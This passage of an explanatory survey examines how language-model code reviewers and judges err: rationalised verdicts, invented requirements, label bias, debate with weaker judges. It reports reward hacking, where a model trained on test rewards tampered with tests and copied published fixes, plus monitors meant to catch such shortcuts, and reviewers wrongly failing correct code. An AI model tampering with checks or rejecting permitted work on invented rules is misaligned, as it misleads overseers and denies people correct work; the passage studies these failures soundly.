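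Wrong passes became rarer, but not by enough to offset the increase in wrong fails. On MBPP, GPT-4o's wrong passes fell from 19 to almost none, while its wrong fails rose from 184 to 451. Its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 56%, when a reviewer that marked everything as a fail would have scored 50%.

Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because the task descriptions are short and a reference solution sometimes implements only one of several sensible readings. But that can't explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many of the same programs when the prompt asked for more. All five models are also old or small by current standards.

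All three prompts put the verdict first, so GPT-4o can't have been misled by a bad argument it had just written. Being asked to explain and repair as well was enough to change its answer. It then had to defend that answer in its explanation, which is close to the definition of a rationalisation.

### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to check whether each verdict agreed with its explanation, without judging the code. This check found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, 147 in Gemini's, 158 in Mistral's and 98 in Llama's. Each model gave at most about 2,900 verdicts under the two longer prompts, so the contradiction rate was at least 2% for GPT-4o and at least 5% for Gemini and Mistral.

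The models contradicted themselves in different ways. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it failed the code and then explained why the code was fine. In 88% of Gemini's, it passed the code and then described a defect. Most of Mistral's and Llama's contradictions were like Gemini's.

The model answered yes, noticed a defect while explaining, and couldn't change its answer. This differs from an override, in which the reviewer already has the finding when it gives the verdict. Asking for the findings first would let the model use them in its verdict, and any contradictions that remained would be overrides if the findings were correct. GPT-4o didn't check whether the defects Gemini described were real.

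Even when verdict and explanation agree, the explanation may be wrong about the cause. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program under the longest prompt, they described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and collection. Some of these mismatches are minor. One reviewer pointed to a loop that stopped at the wrong number, but this counted as a mistake under Jin and Chen's scheme because the reviewer called it missing logic instead of a wrong value.

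### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

An explanation that contradicts the verdict is easy to spot, but a rationalisation that agrees with it can look like a real reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a way to tell some rationalisations from reasons. They asked five small models to choose the better of two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, and they were hard to rank. Two people compared a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

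The judges first saw the summaries without labels. They then saw the same summaries with one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of older summarising software. In further rounds, Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels or replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information.

Write $X$ for the texts, $C$ for the labels and $e$ for the explanation, and let $\phi(e)$ be something measurable about the explanation, such as how much it praises fluency. If the explanation reports what the judge saw in the texts, then

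$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X].$$

Changing the label on a summary shouldn't change a judge's explanation for preferring it. Suppose a judge prefers the same summary under both labels, but praises its natural style when the label names a language model and its faithful wording when the label names the older software. One such case might not show bias, because a summary can have both qualities. But if the praise changes with the label across hundreds of pairs, the texts alone can't explain it.

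The test can expose a rationalisation, but passing it doesn't prove that a judge gave its real reason, because a judge that invents the same explanation every time would also pass. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

The labels had a large effect on the choices. Without them, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in 550 of 1,000 pairs. When a label attributed that summary to a language model, Mistral preferred it in all 1,000. To examine the effect on explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues looked at pairs where the choice was the same with and without the label. In those pairs, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's used language that leaned towards the label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges.

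The paper also reports that the explanations changed drastically, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances deserve little weight. The paper defines distance as $(1 - \cos)/2$, where the cosine is 1 for texts with the same direction of meaning and −1 for opposite ones. The reported values would require cosines of about −0.5 to −0.6, but two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should normally have a positive cosine.

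#### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. They conclude that this made judges more susceptible to labels, because correct labels shifted more verdicts than under the plain prompt. But judges with the plain prompt never declared a tie and already chose the first summary about half the time, so a label could shift only the other half. Judges that used the criteria declared ties in 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs, so labels could shift many more of their verdicts. With labels present, four of the five judges chose the favored summary less often when they used the criteria.

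The second remedy worked better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. It then had to score the summaries from these notes alone, without changing the notes, and the scores determined the choice. Correct labels moved at most about 1% of verdicts towards the favored summary. This procedure makes the verdict depend on the evidence already written down, whereas Drake Brown and colleagues' reviewers could cite evidence and still defer to an expert.

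It is less clear how well the procedure would work when one option is really better. The judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs. Ties were correct for these pairs, but judges that had stopped noticing differences would also have declared them. The experiment also used summaries, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, so disputes can't be settled by running a test. A code reviewer can check at least some of its notes.

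### Reasoning before the verdict

If the reasoning comes first, the verdict can depend on it, but an initial belief can still influence both. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this belief, $B$, from the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers before it reasoned. For a question $Q$, reasoning $R$ and final answer $A$, they write

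$$P(A, R \mid Q, B) = P(R \mid Q, B)\, P(A \mid Q, R, B).$$

$B$ appears in both factors because it can shape what the model writes and how the model uses what it has written. Wan and colleagues found signs of both effects in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models started confident, they wrote less, gave fewer reasons against the other answers, and usually kept their original answer whether or not it was right.

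A model may sometimes be confidently wrong because it lacks a fact, rather than because it is biased, and reasoning can't supply that fact. One of Wan and colleagues' comparisons supports this explanation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while giving the models the relevant facts raised it by 12 to 14 points even without reasoning. Reasoning helped most with mathematical problems, where it added 13 to 28 points. Running a program gives a code reviewer a fact about what it does, so these results favor running the program over thinking about it for longer.

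The reviewer still has to accept a fact that contradicts its earlier view. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. It found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though one model showed almost none.

#### Choosing tests that agree

Confirmation bias can also affect which facts a reviewer collects. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might test 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, but it would also fit if the rule were "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 9 would distinguish the two rules.

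The researchers played this game with 11 models, counting reasoning and ordinary modes separately, and gave each up to 45 rounds. They compared the number of tests that did not fit the model's current guess with the number that did. For Qwen3-32B, turning on reasoning raised the share of rules discovered from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Reasoning seems to have helped these models draw conclusions from their tests without making them look harder for counterexamples.

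Prompts based on methods developed for people helped more. One instructed the model to try a triple with a property opposite to the last one, and another instructed it to track both the rule and its complement. These prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Testing a case that fits the guess can also be useful, because it can disprove the guess if the real rule is narrower. Such tests were less useful in this experiment because the hidden rules were generally broad.

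The same habit could make a reviewer miss the cache key's collision on 117. If it thinks the key is safe and its test of user 7 succeeds, it may go on to test users 8 and 9 of the same two customers, which also succeed. To find the collision, it has to suppose that the key is unsafe and look for pairs that join into the same digits. Otherwise it will have chosen its tests to fit its initial opinion, and its pass will be honest but wrong.

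### Requirements that nobody stated

Suppose a producer has to write a function that turns a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name, so that 1 gives A, 26 gives Z and 27 gives AA. A common solution works out the letters from right to left and stops when the remaining number is 0. If the input is 0, it stops immediately and returns an empty string.

The reviewer decides to test edge cases and writes a test that expects an error for 0. The test fails because the function returns the empty text, so the reviewer reports that the function mishandles invalid input and fails the work. Anyone can rerun the test and get the same result, but the verdict is wrong because the task covered only positive integers and didn't specify what should happen with 0. The reviewer made its mistake when it chose the requirements, before it ran anything, and every later step was sound.

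Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, observed this mistake with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the test writer. In all three independent attempts, the model wrote a test that expected an error for column 0, while the reference program returned empty text. Across three tasks, only 3 of the model's 36 expected results were wrong, but its tests rejected correct code 33% of the time because a single bad test can fail a program. When they gave the model the full list of rules, it made no such mistakes and rejected no correct code.

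The experiments also used real library code as the standard. Without the rules, the test writer rejected correct code 68% of the time on functions from Python's standard library, and every time on tools that handle software version numbers. With the rules, it never rejected correct code in either case. The task descriptions deliberately left out how to handle unusual inputs, so these figures overstate the problem for well-described work. On ordinary algorithmic problems, the rules made no difference.

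Invented requirements seem to be a common source of bad tests. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) examined 100 invalid tests that models had written. The largest group, 28 tests, required behavior that wasn't in the specification. For example, a test might require a function to rearrange the original list when the task is only to return a sorted one. Another 12 tests were invalid because the description was ambiguous or incomplete.

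#### Broader tests and more invented rules

A reviewer can avoid inventing requirements by testing only the examples in the task, but then it will miss defects that those examples don't reveal. *When Verification Explores Too Far*, a pilot study posted as a preprint on Zenodo, measures this trade-off. A model wrote executable checks from a requirement and a function's public interface, without seeing the program under review. Its instructions varied in how closely it had to follow the public examples. The researchers labelled the checks before learning which instructions had produced them, and tested their validity against a program known to be correct.

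In one of the two cases studied, 75% of the checks were valid under the ordinary instructions and covered two useful kinds of behavior. With the strongest encouragement to explore, only 30% were valid, but they covered nine useful kinds, including five that were covered under no other instructions. With a more structured set of instructions, all the checks were valid but covered only one kind. The exact percentages are uncertain because this is a small pilot and a second round of labelling agreed with the first on 81% of a sample.

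A simple calculation shows how quickly bad checks can affect a verdict. If a share $v$ of a reviewer's checks are valid, every invalid check fails correct code, and mistakes are independent, then a reviewer that fails the work after any failed check will wrongly fail correct work with probability

$$1 - v^k$$

after $k$ checks. With $v = 0.75$ and five checks, this is about 76%. Real mistakes cluster, as the three identical tests for column 0 did, so the actual rate would probably be lower. Still, a reviewer that explores widely needs a way to discard its own bad checks.

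The reviewer could compare each expected result with the task's wording before running the check, and report the behavior as a question if the task doesn't settle it. The producer of the column function might be glad to learn what happens with 0. Haeri and Ghelichi note a corresponding weakness in their own method, since tests confined to the written rules won't probe important cases the rules omit.

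#### Taking the requirement from the code

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and treat whatever the program does as the requirement. After reading the faulty cache code, it might write a test that expects user 7 of customer 1 to have the key 17. The test would pass, but it would only confirm that the program runs as written.

Haeri and Ghelichi hid the program from their test writer because models that see faulty code tend to treat the fault as intended. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports the same problem with formal specifications. Some model-written specifications followed the faulty program instead of the stated requirement, so the verifier accepted the program, and the wrong pass would come with a valid formal proof. These cases were much rarer than specifications that failed verification, but they occurred with every model,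 even on structurally simple programs.

Reading one program can also bias a comparison with another. *Valid Evidence Is Not Necessarily Comparable Evidence* examines tests for 16 requirements, keeping the same two candidate programs for each requirement. Changing which program the test writer had seen sometimes changed which program won. Read-only access allows this mistake because the reviewer normally reads the work before deciding how to test it. The reviewer could instead write its main checks from the task description before opening the code.

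### What running the code would change

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly failing a program by their main complaint. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example, and in 13%, that it made a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping one item too early. If such a claim is true, some input produces the wrong output. A reviewer with tools could look for that input and should drop the complaint if the program handles every suspected case correctly.

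Another 14% of the explanations added a requirement and 12% misread one. Running the program wouldn't refute these, because the reviewer would compare the output with the wrong standard. It could even strengthen them, as with column 0, where an opinion about error handling became a reproducible failed test. Similarly, when a reviewer wrongly passes a program, successful tests chosen to agree with its opinion make the verdict look better supported. If a verdict contradicts its own explanation, more test results wouldn't resolve the contradiction unless something forced the reviewer to reconcile the two.

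Jin and Chen tested a form of code execution. When a model failed a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, the software changed the verdict to a pass. Averaged over the five models, wrong fails fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Wrong passes rose slightly in most cases, by up to 2.5 percentage points.

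This shows what execution can do with good tests, but the benchmark's tests come close to an answer key, which a working reviewer seldom has. The reference solutions should pass the benchmark's own tests, so some of the remaining wrong fails probably came from extra tests that demanded more than the task did. Jin and Chen acknowledge that generated tests can go beyond the specification, but they don't count how often this happened.

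An invented requirement can also damage the work after the review, because the producer revises it to pass the failed test. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a function had to write a length of time as text and leave out units that were zero, so one hour should give "1h". The test writer didn't have this rule and wrote tests that required "1h 0m 0s". None of the programs was correct after the producer revised them to satisfy such tests, but all were correct when the test writer had the rule.

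## Comparisons of weaker and stronger reviewers

A stronger reviewer might invent fewer requirements than a weaker one, or it might defend the ones it invents more convincingly. Claims that stronger models make better reviewers tend to conflate how often the verdict is right, how easily a reader can spot a wrong one, and how well the reviewer resists someone else's argument. With the cache key, for instance, a stronger reviewer might find the collision on 117 more often, but write a more persuasive report when it misses it and be just as easy for the producer to persuade.

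### How often the verdict is right

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models as reviewers. Each of the 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench, pairs one piece of AI work with one requirement, and the reviewer says whether the work meets it. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), or the full record of a coding session, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

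In an example adapted from the benchmark, a user asks a coding assistant for a secret key, and the assistant is required not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses but explains that a hidden rule forbids sharing the key. The reviewer passed this response because the assistant had kept the key secret, although the requirement was to keep the instructions secret.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements the reviewer passes and the share of unmet requirements it fails, so a reviewer that passes everything scores 50%.

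| Reviewer | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

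The best models score close to the people, whose scores are inflated because their labels also went into the answer key. Apart from Llama, the models differ by only about nine points on research reports but by almost 19 on coding records, where the evidence for one requirement may be scattered across dozens of commands, failed attempts and repairs. A reviewer's strength seems to matter most when it has a lot to keep track of.

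All these reviewers worked only by reading and couldn't run the code or open the repository. Peng and colleagues had also removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the scores leave out many disagreements over interpretation.

Peng and colleagues read through the strongest models' mistakes and found two kinds. The models sometimes treated partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes added a condition that the requirement didn't contain. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, however, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Opus 4.7 was strict. A team therefore can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether to expect wrong passes or wrong fails.

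These three models also made largely different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the mistakes two models share divided by all the mistakes either makes, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. Some items are evidently hard for all three, but a second reviewer from another developer would still catch many of the first one's mistakes.

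#### Wording, voting and long checklists

Peng and colleagues also tested six of the models with a stricter and a more flexible version of the instructions, on a fifth of the items. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. On coding records, the strict version raised the scores of the two weakest of the six, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, by 11.8 and 8.5 points, and the flexible version lowered both by more than 5. But the strict version also lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, by 9.2 points. The test had only about 170 coding items, so it is safer to conclude that wording can matter a great deal for any of the six.

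Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped, more on coding records than on reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting reduces errors that vary from run to run, but it doesn't help when the reviewer explains away a defect the same way every time. Suppose a reviewer always gets 80% of items right, always gets 8% wrong, and gets the other 12% right seven times in ten. One vote is right 88.4% of the time and a majority of five is right 90.0% of the time, but more votes can't raise accuracy above 92%.

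Every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points, when a single request contained four or five requirements for a coding record. A reviewer that judges a whole change against a list of requirements at once may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

### Reviewing the work or solving the task again

A strong reviewer may be right more often because it examines the work well, or because it could have done the task itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the two in a setting where the reviewer rewrites the answer instead of passing or failing it. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

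- $x_1$: the producer answers alone.
- $x_2$: the reviewer sees the producer's draft, looks for errors and gives its own answer.
- $x_3$: the reviewer answers alone, without a draft.
- $x_4$: the reviewer gets the same instructions as in $x_2$, but with an empty draft, such as a function that does nothing.

The total improvement then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{solving again}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{having a template}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{the draft's content}}$$

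The comparisons used GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), and Humanity's Last Exam (a harder set of expert questions). In the table, the reviewer is the stronger model.

| Task and reviewer | Producer alone | Reviewer with draft | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
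| Science, Gemini Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Programming, GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 87.0% |
| Programming, Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | 43.1% | 86.0% |

On the science questions, Gemini Flash appears to have corrected more than half of the producer's answers, but it would have done slightly better without seeing them. It was the stronger model, and its apparent corrections came almost entirely from answering the questions itself rather than from reviewing the producer's answers.

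The programming results are harder to interpret because an empty function doubled Gemini Flash's accuracy, even though it contained no part of the solution. Ning and colleagues think it turned the task into completing and repairing a submission, including the parts that read input and write output. If so, many of the failures without a draft were probably errors in assembling the submission, and the model could solve more of the problems than its solo score suggests. Comparing real drafts with empty ones is cleaner, since the instructions are the same. In that comparison, real drafts from the weaker producer lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.9 points. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones, and the reviewer may have got stuck in the producer's approach.

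If the same holds for verdicts, which Ning and colleagues didn't test, a strong reviewer's advantage depends on being able to do the task. Such a reviewer notices that the cache key lacks a separator because it has worked out that the key needs one. It could also wrongly fail a producer that solved the problem by a different method, and it would lose much of its advantage once producers take on tasks it can't do.

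The experiment suggests that a reviewer may overturn many correct answers when it can't solve most of the problems itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5-mini answered only 17.5% of questions correctly by itself, the weaker producer got 57 questions right, and GPT-5-mini replaced 37 of those answers with wrong ones. Many of the 57 were probably lucky guesses, with no good argument to persuade the reviewer. On the programming problems, it broke only 17 of 533 correct programs. When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles and had GPT-4o-mini review Gemini Flash's science answers, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 57.6%. That was still much better than the 34.3% GPT-4o-mini scored alone, but it rejected many correct answers.

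### Mistakes that are harder to spot

A reviewer that is wrong one time in twenty may be more dangerous than one that is wrong one time in five if nobody can tell when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured *error verifiability*, which is whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The reader first sees a question and an answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. In a separate trial, a reader sees the explanation too. Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is right or wrong and whether the reader accepted or rejected it without the explanation. Let $v$ be the share of answers in a group that readers judge correctly once they have the explanation. The balanced score is the plain average:

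$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so their overall score is 0.5 however accurate the model is. Under ordinary accuracy, they would score well if the model were usually right.

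Zhu and colleagues applied this to seven models on five benchmarks, two of mathematics and three of factual questions, with 200 questions from each. Three small language models served as readers. To test whether these readers could stand in for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics questions. The reader models agreed with the students moderately well (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. That difference is too small to mean much in a group this size, but the explanations clearly weren't a great help.

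On grade-school mathematics, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 75% to 88% of the questions correctly and had balanced scores of 0.76 to 0.80. Four larger models answered 93% to 98% correctly, but their balanced scores were only 0.57 to 0.65. The difference in balanced scores came from wrong answers. When readers had accepted a small model's wrong answer at first sight, the model's explanation led them to reject the answer 47% to 60% of the time, compared with 7% to 22% for the larger models.

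Zhu and colleagues conclude that models become more persuasive as they improve, without their errors becoming easier to detect. Part of the reason may be less troubling: stronger models mostly miss questions where readers would struggle to spot the error whoever wrote the explanation. A model that gets 98% of 200 questions right misses only a handful, and those are likely to be the hardest questions or ones where the answer key is wrong. As with override rates, a fair test would have weak and strong models explain the same wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar comparison as future work.

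The trend has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest balanced score of the seven models (0.83). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen3 had the highest balanced score by a narrow margin.

Comparing training stages of a single model removes the differences between model families. For two small models, the balanced score rose by 5 to 13 points from the raw model to the finished one on each of the four benchmarks reported, so the claim that training leaves verifiability flat is too strong. Most of the rise came from readers rejecting fewer correct answers. One step, training Tulu 3.1 to produce answers that raters prefer, did appear to make errors harder to catch. The model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 66% to 82%, but readers rejected 60% of the wrong answers they had first accepted,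 down from 72%.

Adding new information to the explanations helped. On mathematics, a model compared each explanation with other attempts at the same question and flagged the disagreements, which raised scores by 2 to 8 points. On factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised scores by 3 to 9 points. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the uncertain ones sound uncertain.

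None of these comparisons involved code review. There, a reader can rerun a witness however fluent the report is, so the worry applies mainly to passing verdicts, which seldom come with one.

### Holding out against another model's argument

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a reviewer weaker than the producer. The producer writes an answer and defends it. In one condition, the reviewer hears only this defence. In the other, it also hears from a critic, a second copy of the producer's model, which argues for or against the answer depending on whether it thinks the answer is right.

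The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new grid. The reviewers saw the whole problem and answer but couldn't run code. Performance is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show how many of the reviewer's correct verdicts included its own checking.

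| Producer and critic | Reviewer | Task | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

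The producer's defence alone made reviewers more willing to accept. On the puzzles, it cut Gemini 3 Flash's wrong fails from 10.8% of all tasks to 0.8% but raised its wrong passes from 13.3% to 18.3%. For Opus 4.5, wrong fails fell from 21.0% to 2.5% and wrong passes rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Adding the critic reduced wrong passes to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 18.5% for Opus 4.5, with wrong fails below 1% for both. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed very few verdicts.

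Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three successful pairings met both conditions and the two others met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough. Both puzzle pairings were among the successes, so the kind of task may also have mattered.

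A summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, puts more weight on the reviewer's capability and suggests that it has to be above some threshold, but the researchers' figures don't establish one. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.79 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when judging answers to the same programming problems, yet only Qwen benefited from having a critic. The two judged answers from different producers, but these scores don't suggest that GPT-OSS-20B was the weaker reviewer. It differed from Qwen in that it mostly stopped checking when a critic was present.

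In an extra test, Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the reviewer of the same programs and arguments. The reviewer's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 without a critic, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 with one. The stronger reviewer could find most of the problems without being told, so the critic had less to add. A simpler prompt also halved the critic's benefit for the 35B model, to 7.3 points.

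#### Four routes to a verdict

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label how reviewers reached their verdicts. In *verification*, the reviewer does its own work, such as tracing the program on a new input. In a *shortcut*, it repeats someone's claim as if that were a check. In *frame inheritance*, it checks, but only against the producer's own account of the problem. In *rationalisation*, it builds an explanation for a wrong verdict.

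Wrong passes mostly came from reviewers doing too little. On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of them involved frame inheritance, and for the two reviewers that gained nothing on programs, 92% to 100% involved shortcuts. Between 67% and 100% of wrong fails were labelled rationalisation, since the reviewer had typically built a long, faulty case against a correct answer. The label is broader than the sense used so far because it doesn't require that the reviewer had already settled on its verdict, so almost any wrong fail with a detailed explanation would qualify. Nobody checked Claude's labels by hand either, so the contrast between the two kinds of error is more trustworthy than the percentages.

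One programming task shows what a critic can add. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. It rejected requests with $s < n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without the critic, the reviewer retraced the sample inputs, completed a table of checks and passed the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the reviewer tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and failed it.

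In a task where GPT-OSS-20B was the reviewer, the critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0. The reviewer wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed the right answer, but the program had no such rule. The reviewer passed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

#### Why a false trace is convincing

Critics objected to a correct answer in 1% to 2% of puzzle tasks but 3% to 11% of programming tasks. On programs, they usually relied on a false trace, an incorrect step-by-step account of what the program does. In one case, the critic left out the step that lowered a counter at the end of each round and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the producer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace.

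A trace looks like a record of an actual run. Each line follows sensibly from the one before, and a reader can find a missing step only by working through the program again. A reviewer that could run the program would see it print 3. A false rule for a grid puzzle is harder to pass off as correct, because it has to fit several worked examples on the page.

Reviewers also wrote false traces on their own. In a task about forming two teams, the producer and the critic both correctly said that the program worked. The reviewer, Qwen3.5-35B, still failed it, claiming that the program wrote to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last element. The line just above prevented that. The reviewer supported its claim with two traces of the same example that contradicted each other. This is one of the clearest known cases of a reviewer arguing itself into a wrong fail, because nobody had suggested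 the conclusion to it. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the reviewer to distrust the producer's defence and work out its own trace.

It is still unclear whether stronger reviewers are harder to persuade. The larger Qwen reviewer needed a critic less, but this shows only that it was more accurate, since nobody tried to mislead it. Results for Claude models are mixed. Opus 4.7 abandoned correct verdicts because of an expert's false note far more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, while Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Sonnet 5.

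### When the producer gets stronger too

As reviewers improve, the work they check is changing too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Elasky and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their models solved 60% to 74% of tasks but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But that comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a reviewer that accepted every answer would be right as often as the producer was.

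The Qwen team judges a checking method by three qualities. A method is *scalable* if it is practical to use on a huge number of attempts, *faithful* if it reflects what the user wants, and *robust* if it stays reliable on unusual work and when the producer is learning to satisfy it. The team thinks most methods have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Model reviewers are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive.

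One of their experiments used a model reviewer with full access to the code. Each of the 104 tasks was to write a complete program from a written description. Various models attempted the tasks, and the team kept up to four attempts per task that differed in how many of the original project's tests they passed. The reviewer, Qwen-Plus, inspected and scored these attempts without having the tests, and the team checked how often the attempt it scored highest also passed the most tests.

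Some early reviewers read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the whole program wouldn't start. Some repaired the producer's code before scoring it, and others ran the producer's own tests instead of writing new ones. Some excused a failed test by reasoning that the program's different behavior was acceptable. Read-only access would prevent the repairs but not the excuses. The team doesn't report how common the excuses were, and some may have been fair, given how much the descriptions left open.

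The team revised the instructions to deal with each habit in turn. The reviewer chose the best attempt 57.9% of the time with the first revision and 67.4% with the fourth, but 59.6% with a fifth that added long lists of rules. With about a hundred tasks, some of these differences could be chance. The average gap between the chosen attempt's test score and the best available score hardly changed, from 8.6 percentage points with the first revision to 8.9 with the fourth.

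#### Does every fixed check wear out?

The paper's central claim is that no fixed check stays adequate as producers improve, so developers have to keep improving checks and producers together. Its best evidence comes from training a model, Qwen-Turbo, to fix software bugs, with passing tests as the reward. The model learned to look up published fixes and tamper with tests. By the end of training, an average of 28.6% of its attempts across three benchmarks passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut. The team then added a monitor that penalised such shortcuts and updated its list as new ones appeared. That share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

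The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the score, so any shortcut it missed would count as a clean success, and the true improvement may be smaller. A second experiment shows that running the work can help. The producer learned to write longer and longer code when a reviewer scored web pages from source code and screenshots, but code length stayed stable when the reviewer's software clicked through the running page.

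The claim is too broad if it covers every kind of check. A better prover still can't get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel unless the kernel has a bug. A check that only approximates what people want does become less reliable as the producer improves. *The Verification Horizon* is also about training, where a producer gets thousands of chances to discover what the reviewer will let through. A reviewer that sees each change once faces much less of this pressure, though a producer that revises its work until it passes applies some.

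### Strength, family and age

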